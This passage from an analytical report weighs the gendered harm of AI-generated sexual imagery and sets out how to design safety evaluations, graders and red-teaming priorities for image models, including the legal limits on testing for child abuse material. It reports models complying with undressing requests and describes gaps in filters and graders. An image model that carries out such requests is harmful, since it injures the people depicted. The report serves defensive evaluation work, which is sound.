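In the 2026 survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated abuse. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, and victims of each gender experience the same number of events, the burdens are equal when:

**women's severity ÷ men's severity = 10.2 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 2.7**

In a population with 100,000 men and 100,000 women, 10,200 men and 3,800 women would be victims. If each male victim suffered one unit of harm, each female victim would have to suffer about 2.7 units for the total harm to women to equal the total harm to men. Given sampling error alone, this ratio could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.2.

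Using the mental health ratio of 1.69 as a severity weight would give women a burden of about 6,400 units, or 63% of men's. But the ratio only compares how many victims reported mental health damage. If the women who reported it were also hurt 1.6 times as badly as the men who did, the combined ratio would be 2.7, which would make women's burden about equal to men's. The 1.69 also covers every kind of image-based abuse, mostly by people the victim knew, and may not apply to fakes.

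The break-even ratio depends heavily on the prevalence figures:

| Abuse measured | Men | Women | Break-even severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse, 2026 | 10.2% | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| Altered images, 2023 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| Any image-based abuse, 2023 | 22.7% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| AI-generated abuse, 2026, with the false-answer rates assumed earlier | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |

With a weight of 1.69, women would bear the larger burden in every row except the first. Better data on false answers could therefore resolve more of the disagreement than a more precise measure of distress.

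The number of images per victim also matters. If the average female victim appeared in three times as many images as the average male victim, and harm rose in proportion, the break-even ratio per image would fall from 2.7 to 0.9. Women would then bear the larger burden even if each image harmed men and women equally.

Prevalence and severity must also describe the same victims. The surveys measure both among people who know about the abuse. An analyst who raises the estimate of women's prevalence to include victims who never found out can't assume that they suffer as much as the women who did. They aren't distressed by the image now, although someone has wronged them and they may find out later.

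### What onlookers believe

Public opinion is one possible source of severity weights. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues tested how the gender and race of the person shown affect that opinion. A graphic designer made nude images of six invented people, a woman and a man of each of three races (Black, East Asian and white). The women's bodies were identical apart from skin tone, as were the men's. Each of the 1,925 participants saw one image and imagined that someone had used an app to make it from a clothed photograph on social media, then posted it. They rated the harm to the victim, the victim's blame and the perpetrator's responsibility from 1 to 5, separately for creating the image and sharing it.

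| Rated by or about | Harm from creation | Harm from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Female victims | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Male victims | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Female participants | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Male participants | 3.98 | 4.01 |

Participants thought that women suffered more, but the gap of about 0.14 points was small compared with the spread of individual answers, and average ratings were high for both genders. The participant's own gender made almost twice as much difference as the victim's. The researchers expected participants to blame female victims more than male ones but found no significant difference.

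The victim's race had no overall effect. American participants, however, rated the harm from creating the image at 3.78 for the Black woman, 4.05 for the East Asian woman and 4.11 for the white woman. British and Australian participants showed no such pattern. The American result fits the researchers' prediction that racial stereotypes would lead people to take harm to Black women less seriously. But a single face represented each combination of race and gender, so participants may have been reacting to something else about that face. Adjusting for apparent age, attractiveness and realism did not change the pattern, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

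The harm ratings are also rough. They combine answers to three questions, including one about whether the victim might benefit from the image, and these answers were only moderately consistent with each other. Participants also knew that the person they were looking at did not exist.

These ratings are better evidence of how a victim's classmates, a juror or a police officer might react than of what victims go through, which none of them measures. If an officer wrongly assumes that a Black woman is less upset than a white woman would be, the officer may give her less help and so add to her harm.

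### Women who withdraw from public life

A fake of one politician may also discourage other women from standing for office. The burden formula leaves these women out because they are not victims. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026) lists women's withdrawal from public debate and a chilling effect from online abuse among the harms linked to AI. Its summary doesn't estimate how many women withdraw, and online abuse covers much more than sexual fakes. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2020 study of sexual deepfakes on Twitter, which concluded that the deepfakes disproportionately targeted women and served to silence them. Researchers can learn from the posts whom abusers target and perhaps why, but to measure whether women were silenced, they need evidence of what women did afterwards.

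Even a small assumed harm from withdrawal can make up most of the total. Suppose a targeted politician suffers 20 units of harm, and 1,000 women who are considering a political career hear about it. If each loses 0.05 units, together they lose 50, more than the politician, but if each loses 0.005, they lose only 5. No questionnaire could reliably tell such small effects apart, so adding a guessed figure to the total would make the result look more precise than it is.

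Researchers could instead study behaviour by comparing women legislators who appear in fakes with similar colleagues who do not, and recording how often each group speaks, posts or stands for re-election. Studying only sitting members would miss the worst cases, which are the women who resigned or never stood. A survey of potential candidates could reach some of these women. It should ask separately about sexual fakes, threats of violence and ordinary insults, and include men, since some of them may also withdraw.

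### Who should set the weights

Victims' reports are the best starting point, but someone still has to judge how many months of anxiety are as bad as losing a job. The general public is poorly placed to make that judgement alone. Weighting harms by the American ratings, measured from the bottom of the scale, would count the creation of a fake of a Black woman about 11% less than one of a white woman. Henry and colleagues also found that people's judgements of AI-generated abuse vary with who the target is and how someone uses the image. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in harm, and some may be prejudice. Lawmakers have made similar mistakes. According to Flynn and colleagues, fake images were left out of intimate image law in England and Wales before new legislation in 2023 on the grounds that they did less harm.

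A developer has a conflict of interest in setting the weights, because it could choose the ones that make its existing safeguards look best. An independent panel would be more credible, particularly if it included clinicians, researchers, and male, female and LGBTQ+ victims. The panel should give each type of event a weight before seeing how any model performs. A higher weight for one gender would need evidence that the same event does more damage to that group. Researchers could gather this evidence by asking victims how each event affected them, with "no impact" as a possible answer, and recording consequences such as time off work or moving house.

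The panel would not always have to agree on one number. If the developer's priorities stay the same whether women's severity is set at 1, 1.7 or 2.7 times men's, the disagreement makes no practical difference. If the priorities change, the developer should publish the weight at which that happens.

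## Safety evaluations: building the harm distribution into the test

To estimate how much harm an image model does, a developer needs more than severity weights. It also has to know how many abusive requests users make about each group and how often the model carries them out:

**H = Σ (V × c × s)**

Here V is the number of abusive requests about people in one group, c is the compliance rate for those requests, and s is the average severity of the harm when the model complies. The developer multiplies the three numbers for each group and adds up the results. Audits of demand give a rough estimate of V, a safety evaluation measures c, and victims' reports inform s.

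A single compliance rate for all requests can hide a serious weakness. In this invented example, two models each receive 100,000 abusive requests a month:

| | Requests | Severity | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a hijab | 90,000 | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Women wearing a hijab | 5,000 | 2 | 20% | 1% |
| Men | 5,000 | 1 | 1% | 20% |
| **Overall compliance rate** | | | **1.95%** | **1.95%** |
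| **Expected harm** | | | **3,850** | **2,900** |

Both models carry out 1,950 requests, but Model A causes a third more harm. Women wearing a hijab are the subject of 5% of the requests to Model A and suffer 52% of the harm it causes. An engineer could not tell from the overall rate alone that either model had a particular weakness, or which one to fix.

The formula counts requests, and one user can make many. If a model complies with 1% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one image. Evaluators should therefore include repeated attempts in V or measure how often persistent users succeed.

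### Choosing requests and subjects

An evaluator begins by deciding which edits count as abuse. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires both an identifiable person and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. Under that definition, editing someone into a bikini or removing her hijab would not count as a failure.

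To compare men and women, an evaluator should match requests by what the resulting image would show, not by their wording. Bouchaud and Semenzin asked nine popular image-editing models on Hugging Face for a topless version of an AI-generated person, and seven complied. The same request about a man might produce an ordinary beach photograph, so an evaluator could ask for full nudity in both cases. One request per model can reveal that a model has no protection, but it can't measure how often the model complies.

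Evaluators must next choose whose pictures to use. Qiwei and colleagues rejected real photographs, even of people who had consented, because the procedure could still harm them. They instead generated 648 images of clothed adults, three for every combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. *ACE* (2025), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from image models, describes a smaller test with 200 generated people, half of them men.

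BodyBench tests a defence in which people add noise too faint to see to their own photographs before posting them, in the hope that later edits will fail. Earlier test sets contained 42 and 75 pictures, including animals and objects, and used harmless edits such as a new background. On BodyBench, only one configuration of the four methods worked well, and its score fell from 0.951 out of 1 to 0.283 under more realistic conditions. Qiwei and colleagues stress that they included equal numbers of men and women to allow controlled comparisons, not because abuse affects both equally. Their published results combine men and women.

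Everyone in BodyBench wears a long-sleeved shirt and jeans. This prevents differences in clothing from distorting comparisons between nationalities, but it means the benchmark cannot show whether a model treats a woman in a sari or a swimsuit differently.

Image models also generate some kinds of people more often than others. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated 86.5% of generated images as showing one of the three lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and 74% as showing someone aged 18 to 34. An evaluator who asks only for pictures of people will therefore test mostly young, light-skinned subjects. The request has to specify skin tone, age and body type, and someone has to check that the images match. Participants also thought that 2.4% of the images showed someone under 18. At that rate, about 16 of 648 images meant to show adults would appear to show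 children, and the evaluator would have to remove them before making any sexual request.

### Running the requests

Results for a model apply only to the product in which the evaluator tested it. A model that refuses sexual edits inside a company's app may carry them out in a demo without the company's filters. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to read the source code of the most popular image and video demos on Hugging Face. Only 3% of the demos contained a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. People can also use a single company's product in several ways. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, tested Grok through the phone app, the website and the account that replies to posts on X.

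Results can also go out of date within days. Benzinga describes a test in which Grok produced non-consensual sexualised images for reporters in most cases, including when they said the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. A few days later Grok produced them less often, though still at a significant rate. An evaluation should therefore state the date, the model version and how testers accessed the model. Automation would make tests easier to repeat. In August 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin ran a prototype that automatically found Hugging Face demos that could produce synthetic intimate images.

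Evaluators cannot safely run the full test for children. As a partial substitute, they can disconnect the image generator and record only whether the filters block a request. This doesn't show what the model would have generated if the filters had failed.

### How to divide 1,000 tests

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 test requests and it refuses them all. The true compliance rate could still be above zero. If that rate is c, the chance that the model refuses n requests in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for c gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the usual upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures.

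| | Tests on women | Tests on men | Upper limit for women | Upper limit for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by demand on Hugging Face | 950 | 50 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With the first split, a model could get a perfect result and still undress one man in every 17. A perfect result with the second split would rule out that rate, but the limit for women would be looser.

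After an equal split, the evaluator can weight the results, as researchers do when a survey oversamples a small group. Suppose the model fails five of the 500 tests on women (1%) and 40 of the 500 on men (8%). The raw failure rate is 4.5%, but it describes a world in which half of all abusive requests are about men. To estimate the rate on Hugging Face, the evaluator weights each group's result by its share of demand:

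**(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 8%) = 1.35%**

Women were the subject of 81% of Grok's images showing minimal attire. If they were also the subject of 81% of requests, the rate would be 2.3%. The evaluator can recalculate the rate this way without running new tests.

Weighting reduces precision only slightly in this example. The margin of error for the overall rate is about 0.8 percentage points with the equal split and 0.7 with the demand split. But the equal split gives a much more precise rate for men. The demand split would be expected to produce four failures in 50 tests, and the true rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 19%. With the equal split's 40 failures in 500 tests, the range is about 6% to 11%. Testing the groups equally and weighting the results afterwards is therefore the better default, unless the evaluator cares only about the overall rate.

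Splitting tests equally requires more tests as the number of groups grows. BodyBench has 54 combinations of gender and nationality, with 12 pictures of each, and a model that passed 12 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tests per combination, or 16,200 in total. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee 300 tests for each group that matters most and divide the rest by expected harm. With two groups and 1,000 tests, the evaluator could run 300 on men and 700 on women. If the model passed them all, the limits would be 1% for men and 0.4% for women.

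These limits assume that the tests are independent, which they won't be if the evaluator reuses the same faces. Suppose 500 requests cover 20 people, with 25 requests about each. If results for the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 requests provide about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 2%. Testing new faces therefore usually adds more information than testing new wordings. The limits also apply only to the kinds of request on the evaluator's list, and real abusers may make other kinds.

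### What automated graders get wrong

A human or automated grader has to judge whether each output is abusive, because counting refusals is not enough. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes how Google's Nano Banana Pro often changes a harmful request and returns a harmless picture. Counting every returned picture as compliance would overstate how often this model produces abusive images.

Large evaluations usually use software to grade images. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an AI grader judged each image ten times and the evaluators used the consensus. Repetition removes some random mistakes but not a bias that affects all ten judgements.

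Some graders measure how much skin an image shows. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) gives one such formula, in which each term is the area that the software assigns to that part of the picture:

**skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothes + hair)**

Qiwei and colleagues combine this score with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. The score barely changes when a hijab is removed, because the edit replaces clothing with hair and both count equally in the denominator. Hairstyles can affect the score too. If body skin covers 50 units of a picture, the face 5, clothes 40 and hair 5, the score is 50%. If long hair adds another 20 units outside the outline of the body, the score falls to 42%. A cut-off of 45% would then flag the edit of the short-haired person but not that of the long-haired person, although both expose the same amount of skin. If someone is already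 wearing a swimsuit in the original picture, the score may be high before the model changes anything. Comparing each output with the original would correct for that.

Software may also recognise skin less reliably on some people than on others. Qiwei and colleagues found that their tools often undercounted skin in pictures with protective noise, and warn that both may have other biases. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that the accuracy of three classifiers on artistic nudes varied with gender and artistic style. Art is an unusual test case, but the same kind of software may also be less accurate for some people in ordinary photographs.

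A grader's errors can make a model look safer for the group the grader handles worst. If d is the proportion of abusive images that the grader detects and f is the proportion of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then:

**reported rate = c × d + (1 − c) × f**

Suppose the true compliance rate is 2% for both light-skinned and dark-skinned women, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs in each group (f). If it detects 95% of the abusive images of light-skinned women but only 70% of those of dark-skinned women (d), the reported rates are 2.9% and 2.4%. The model appears to protect dark-skinned women better only because the grader misses more of the abuse. Evaluators can recover each group's true rate with (reported rate − f) ÷ (d − f). Measuring d and f requires human-labelled images, with enough examples from every group. People should also review the flagged outputs, because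 more than a third of them in this example are harmless.

Sorting results by group can introduce further mistakes. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three programs that guess gender from faces and found that their accuracy varied with gender and race. An evaluator who generates the subjects can instead record each subject's intended characteristics at the start and have people check them.

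Apparent age is harder to handle because a grader that overestimates it will record an image of a child as adult nudity. Independent checks are scarce. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect previously unknown child abuse images, and suggests that their makers publish separate results for photographs and AI-generated images. Results by apparent age, sex and skin tone would be just as useful.

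Finally, a model may fail to produce an abusive image because it draws badly. In BodyBench, pictures with no protection scored 0.489 on a scale where 1 means complete protection. Some of the edits had failed, and the detectors probably missed some that succeeded. If a model is worse at drawing men's bodies, men will appear better protected until the next version improves. Running the same requests on a version without safeguards shows how much of the apparent protection comes from weak drawing.

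### Whose judgement counts as correct?

Developers check automated graders against human judgement, but people also disagree with each other. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people from varied backgrounds. One part covers 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025).

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, of which 300 are sexual. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 people judged each pair. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women were more likely than men to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black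 raters compared with white raters. Both gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

These small differences can still change an evaluation's result. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that, in each category of harm, women would flag nine to 14 images that men would pass. For the sexual images, that is 3% to 5% of the set, more than most of the failure rates that OpenAI reports for sexual content. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Few people would dispute whether a fully nude picture is sexual, so the rater's background probably matters more for bikini edits, suggestive poses and religious dress.

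A majority vote can override the raters who understand an image best. If two of 25 raters are Muslim and only they recognise the removal of a hijab as abuse, the evaluation records the output as safe by 23 votes to 2. Publishing the ratings by group would reveal the disagreement, but the developer would still need a rule for resolving it. When an edit targets a particular group, ratings from that group's members should count for more, because they know better what the exposure would mean.

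AI raters are not yet a convincing substitute for human raters. Rastogi and colleagues told a small version of Google's Gemma model to judge images as a member of each demographic group would. The correlation between the model's ratings and that group's real ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A larger model might do better, but an evaluator would have to confirm this with human raters from each group.

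### What system cards report

A system card or model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has passed or failed. Recent cards for image and video models say little about sexual images of real people:

| Model | Sexual content that passed the safeguards | Separate figure for real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 1.60% with a person's likeness, 3.96% without | Yes |
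| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | Only a total for all kinds of harm, 0.87% | No |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | 0.52% or 1.04%, depending on the version | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | No figure | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google) | No figure | No |

None of the five cards gives results by the depicted person's gender, race or age.

The most relevant figure comes from OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), because the card separates sexual videos that use someone's likeness from those that do not. OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that lacked the usual refusals, then measured how many of the unsafe ones its filters blocked. The 1.60% is therefore a share of unsafe videos, not of requests.

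The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it generates an image. In ordinary mode, 3,112 adversarial prompts led to 685 harmful images, of which the filters missed 27. In thinking mode, 6,944 attempts led to 464 harmful images, of which the filters missed 58. The missed images as a share of attempts, which measures how likely a requester is to succeed, are almost equal in the two modes (0.87% and 0.84%). As a share of harmful images, which measures how well the filters work, they are 3.9% in ordinary mode and 12.5% in thinking mode.

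Rates from different tests are not comparable either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a 1.64% failure rate for the older Images 2.0 system, nearly twice the rate in that system's own card. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed between the two tests.

The Images 2.5 results for sexual content seem to come from very few failures. All the published percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with one failure for the better of the two new versions, two for the other and four for Images 2.0, though multiples of these numbers would also fit. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences is statistically significant. The card also places "compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category called "Other", alongside religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Neither category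 shows how often the system would undress a real woman.

Google publishes less about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) give detailed scores, with margins of error, for skills such as editing characters and rendering text. Both list sexually explicit content among the things Google tries to prevent and describe the types of safety testing, but neither gives the results. XSafeAI found that Nano Banana Pro, Google's other name for Gemini 3 Pro Image, gave safe outputs in 52% of tests on a general benchmark. That benchmark also covers subjects such as violence, so the figure doesn't measure how safely the model handles intimate images.

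xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out Grok's ban on such images and a process for removing them. A removal process helps only after someone has made the image, and it doesn't give outsiders a compliance rate. The best evidence on Grok has come from audits of its public output and reporters' tests. OpenAI and Google have since issued cards for newer image models, Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1.

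Adding a breakdown to the existing tests would not be enough, because they use too few prompts. If OpenAI divided 193 prompts equally between women and men and the model passed every test, the true failure rate for each group could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 prompts for each group, that limit would fall to 1%. The card could publish the number of tests and failures alongside the rates. Because such a table could show abusers whom the model protects least, a developer would have good reason to fix a large gap before publishing it, but not to avoid measuring it.

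## Red-teaming priorities: should effort follow the victims?

An evaluator can test every group equally and weight the results afterwards. Red-teamers have no such remedy, because no weighting can recover a failure that nobody looked for. They have to choose where to look, and the obvious choice is wherever people suffer most. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm from synthetic intimate images falls mostly on certain groups.
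2. Red-teaming finds failures that developers can fix.
3. Testers' time is scarce.
4. Testers should therefore divide their time between groups in proportion to the harm each group suffers.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an hour of testing prevents more harm where there is more harm to prevent. This is the weakest part of the argument, although the stated premises need some qualification too.

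### How well the premises hold

Whether harm falls mostly on women depends on how it is measured. In the 2026 adult survey, more men than women reported AI-generated abuse. For a red team, requests are a better guide than survey answers because a model's safeguards act on requests. On Hugging Face, requests to sexualise women outnumbered those about men by 19 to one. Men would bear more of the harm there only if the average request about a man did more than 19 times as much harm as the average request about a woman. A red team can also ignore harm that doesn't involve the model, such as a blackmailer's bluff about having an image.

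Finding a failure prevents nothing until someone fixes it, and a fix does not reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse. Even a good fix may only send the requester to another model. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that seven of the nine popular models they tried would undress a person, so fixing one would have left six that still did.

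Human testers' time is scarcer than computing time. Software can easily retest for a known failure every time a model changes, but it is much worse at detecting an unfamiliar kind of abuse. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of scalable methods and of standard test data among the obstacles to assessing models for child safety. Human testers should therefore focus on failures that automated tests are likely to miss.

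### Burden and preventable burden

The preventable burden is the harm that a given amount of extra testing can be expected to prevent:

**preventable burden = B × d × r**

B is the yearly harm done through the model, d is the chance that the next 100 hours of testing find a flaw the developer can fix, and r is the share of the harm that the fix would prevent, after allowing for requesters who switch to another tool. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that a single flaw accounts for all the harm in each row.

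| Misuse | B | d | r | Preventable burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing women | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 200 |
| Sexual images of children | 4,000 | 10% | 40% | 160 |
| Fakes used to extort men | 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 60 |
| Removing religious dress | 1,500 | 60% | 40% | 360 |

In this example, removing religious dress ranks first by preventable burden, even though it ranks last by burden. Testers have already spent hundreds of hours trying to make the model undress women and would probably find nothing new in another 100, while nobody has tested whether it will remove religious dress. Extortion gangs mostly run their own software, so fixing this model would do little for their victims. A team that divided 100 hours in proportion to burden would spend 57 testing for the undressing of women and only nine testing for the removal of religious dress.

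A large burden can still outweigh a low chance of finding another flaw. If that chance were 9% instead of 5% for the protection of women, the first row would equal the last. A team that knows nothing about d should therefore start with the largest burden, then adjust as it learns from its own records. If it found 20 new flaws in its first 100 hours on one kind of misuse and only one in the latest 100, the next 100 are probably better spent elsewhere. The ranking also changes once the developer fixes something, so it makes sense to assign hours in small blocks.

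The table counts only harm. A developer that owes everyone basic protection would guarantee some testing for each group, including men, whatever the ranking.

### Where harm data can mislead

The number of flaws a red team finds for each group depends partly on how long it spends testing for that group. Suppose a model has the same number of flaws for two groups, and testers find one flaw every ten hours. A team that spends 90 hours on the first group and ten on the second will find nine flaws and one. Someone who reads only the totals could conclude that the first group needs nine times as much attention and repeat the imbalance in next year's plan. Comparing flaws found per hour avoids this mistake.

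Victims missing from the data are harder to correct for. A gay man who is not out may never report a fake of himself. Request logs don't depend on victims coming forward, but they rarely show anyone's sexuality. Ignoring the harm data would not help him, because testers would then rely on hunches that may overlook the same people. Teams would do better to reserve some testing hours for groups with little data and to plan for the top of the plausible range. If sampling error alone means that a group's true prevalence could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, the team can plan for 12% until there is a better estimate.

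Some rare harms are so grave that they may deserve priority over common ones. In the Hugging Face log, requests to sexualise women outnumbered sexual requests about minors by about 12 to one, though the two counts may overlap. Children would bear more of the total harm if the average request about a child did more than about 12 times as much harm as the average request about a woman. Many people would put the ratio far higher, and others would reject the comparison. A developer can guarantee a minimum amount of work on child safety without settling this dispute.

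The record so far suggests that methods of misuse change faster than targets, although past victims may still be a poor guide to future misuse. Women's share has stayed between 81% and 99% in the main counts of synthetic images, requests and models since 2019. But AI-generated child abuse videos went from rare to common in the IWF's figures within a year, and Grok's image output surged within days once bikini edits became a craze. A team that chose its methods from the previous year's cases would have been poorly prepared for both. Red teams can use past harm to decide whose pictures to test with, while spending much of their time on new features such as video.

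Many flaws have nothing to do with who is in the picture. If a filter fails to run on one version of an app, it leaves everyone unprotected, and testers will find the gap whether they use pictures of women or men. Work on the most common targets therefore protects other people too, which weakens the case for matching testing hours closely to each group's burden. Extra hours on a particular group are most useful where the model could fail that group alone, as with religious dress. Whenever testers find a flaw, they should spend a few minutes repeating the request with other kinds of people, and do so again after the fix, because a filter retrained only on images of women may still miss images of men.

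### Who should do the testing

*STAR* (2024) describes a red-teaming method that generates each tester's instructions from a template, so that organisers can steer effort towards chosen risks, at no extra cost according to the paper. The method matches people to tasks by expertise and demographic group, and when raters disagree, an arbitration step takes their reasoning into account. STAR was designed for language models, but the approach would suit image models too. A template could specify the subject's gender, clothing and country, and organisers could check the completed instructions to see which combinations nobody had tried.

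Matching matters because testers can only report abuse that they recognise. Outsiders may miss the harm in a fake that removes a woman's hijab, or in one that shows a man kissing another man, which contains no nudity but could put him in danger in a country where homosexuality is a crime. People from the same community may also disagree about which clothing is intimate, so one Muslim tester cannot speak for all Muslim women. Written reasons let the developer see whether raters disagree about the picture or about the rule.

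People can be qualified to red-team because they have experience with this abuse, even if they don't belong to a targeted group. A helpline worker may know that a modest but believable fake sent to a victim's employer can do more damage than an explicit one that nobody believes. Meta (2024) says it works with experts when it red-teams its generative models for child exploitation.

Demographic matching gives the most distressing material to the people most likely to see themselves in it, and survivors could find the work especially painful. Developers can reduce the exposure by asking matched testers to design requests and judge written descriptions, and by using software to sort the outputs first. When people must look at images, sensible precautions include blurred previews, short shifts and the right to stop without losing pay. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*,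 a post on the blog Pixel Envy, says that companies often outsource red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. A contractor who needs the next assignment may not feel free to refuse a task, so paying for the work does not remove the developer's duty of care.

### When the test itself is a crime

For adult images, testers can use invented people or consenting volunteers, but neither makes it lawful to generate child sexual abuse material in the UK. Creating or possessing such material is illegal there even if AI made it, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing for this material or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. Leaving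 a model untested is also risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for abuse material that users generate.

Many companies have nevertheless promised to test. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, launched the Safety by Design commitments. Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies that signed, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI; xAI is not on the list. In Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company promises to assess its own models' potential to generate abuse material before hosting them, for example by red-teaming.

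The signatories also agreed to publish their progress, but Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) reports that some met this commitment with transparency reports they already produced. Outsiders therefore have no common measure of how much testing each company does. Portnoff, who works at Thorn, lists legal ambiguity about red-teaming for images and video as another obstacle to assessing models.

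The main indirect test relies on what Thorn calls compositionality. If a model can produce an image of a child and, separately, an image of a nude adult, the tester assumes that it could combine the two. This test avoids creating anything illegal, but it gives only a yes or no and can't show how often the finished product's filters would stop a user. Stability AI applies the same idea to training in its principles, where it promises to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content.

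But removing one of the two ingredients may not be enough. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports preliminary work by the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles and colleagues. After they filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, the model could still produce a combined concept, a child wearing glasses. A model that seems to lack one ingredient could therefore pass the indirect test and still be dangerous.

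### The UK scheme

The UK government announced a legal route for direct testing in November 2025. The resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences, including making indecent images of children and creating intimate images of adults without consent. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation, and the regulations can make breaching the conditions a crime.

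The law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), dates the Act's approval to 29 April 2026. The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June, but ministers do not appear to have used it yet. Until they do, no tester can rely on the new defence. AISI says the government will authorise only a small number of organisations, after consulting experts on how to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

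The Act permits testing but does not require it. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted testing to be mandatory. Another part of the Act gives companies some reason to test for images of adults. It is now an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A company that had never tested its safeguards would struggle to prove that. The offence covers only products that a reasonable person would consider intended for making such images, so many general image models may fall outside it.

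The testing defence does not cover this new offence. A researcher who modifies an open model to find out whether others could turn it into a nudifying tool might therefore have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, even if authorised to test. Ministers could close this gap, because the Act lets them change the list of offences.

### Proposals in the United States

Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child abuse material, but Mithani notes that state exemptions give no protection from stricter federal laws. The restrictions also slow lawful work. Thorn's engineers cannot review abuse images themselves, so when one of their models performs badly, they have to wait for feedback from partners who can. One engineer told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

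Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that protects testers from prosecution if they meet set conditions. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter saying it will not prosecute good-faith testing, much as it did for cybersecurity researchers in 2022. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, and arranging private agreements with every company in the industry would take too long. After the Grok episode, Pfefferkorn repeated her call for legislation in a New York Times article, which Newser summarised.

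Congress does not appear to have created such protection. A related bill, introduced in July 2025, would limit the civil liability of developers who follow a voluntary framework for removing abuse material from training data, but it would not help someone who needs to test a model's outputs. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since the bill's introduction.

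Offenders could abuse a safe harbour by posing as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would make false claims easier to detect. But this would also exclude independent auditors, and independent groups and journalists produced most of the public evidence about Grok. If a few outside organisations were authorised, as the UK plans to do, companies with a commercial interest in the result would not do all the testing. In the invented table, if legal testing raised the chance of finding a child-safety flaw from 10% to 40%, the preventable burden for children would rise from 160 to 640, and child safety would move from third place to first.

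## Refusal policies: equal rules and unequal effects

A red team can show what a model will do, but the developer must decide which requests the model should refuse. The same rule can affect groups very differently, because abusers target some groups more than others and filters misclassify some bodies more often.

### Five rules and five pictures

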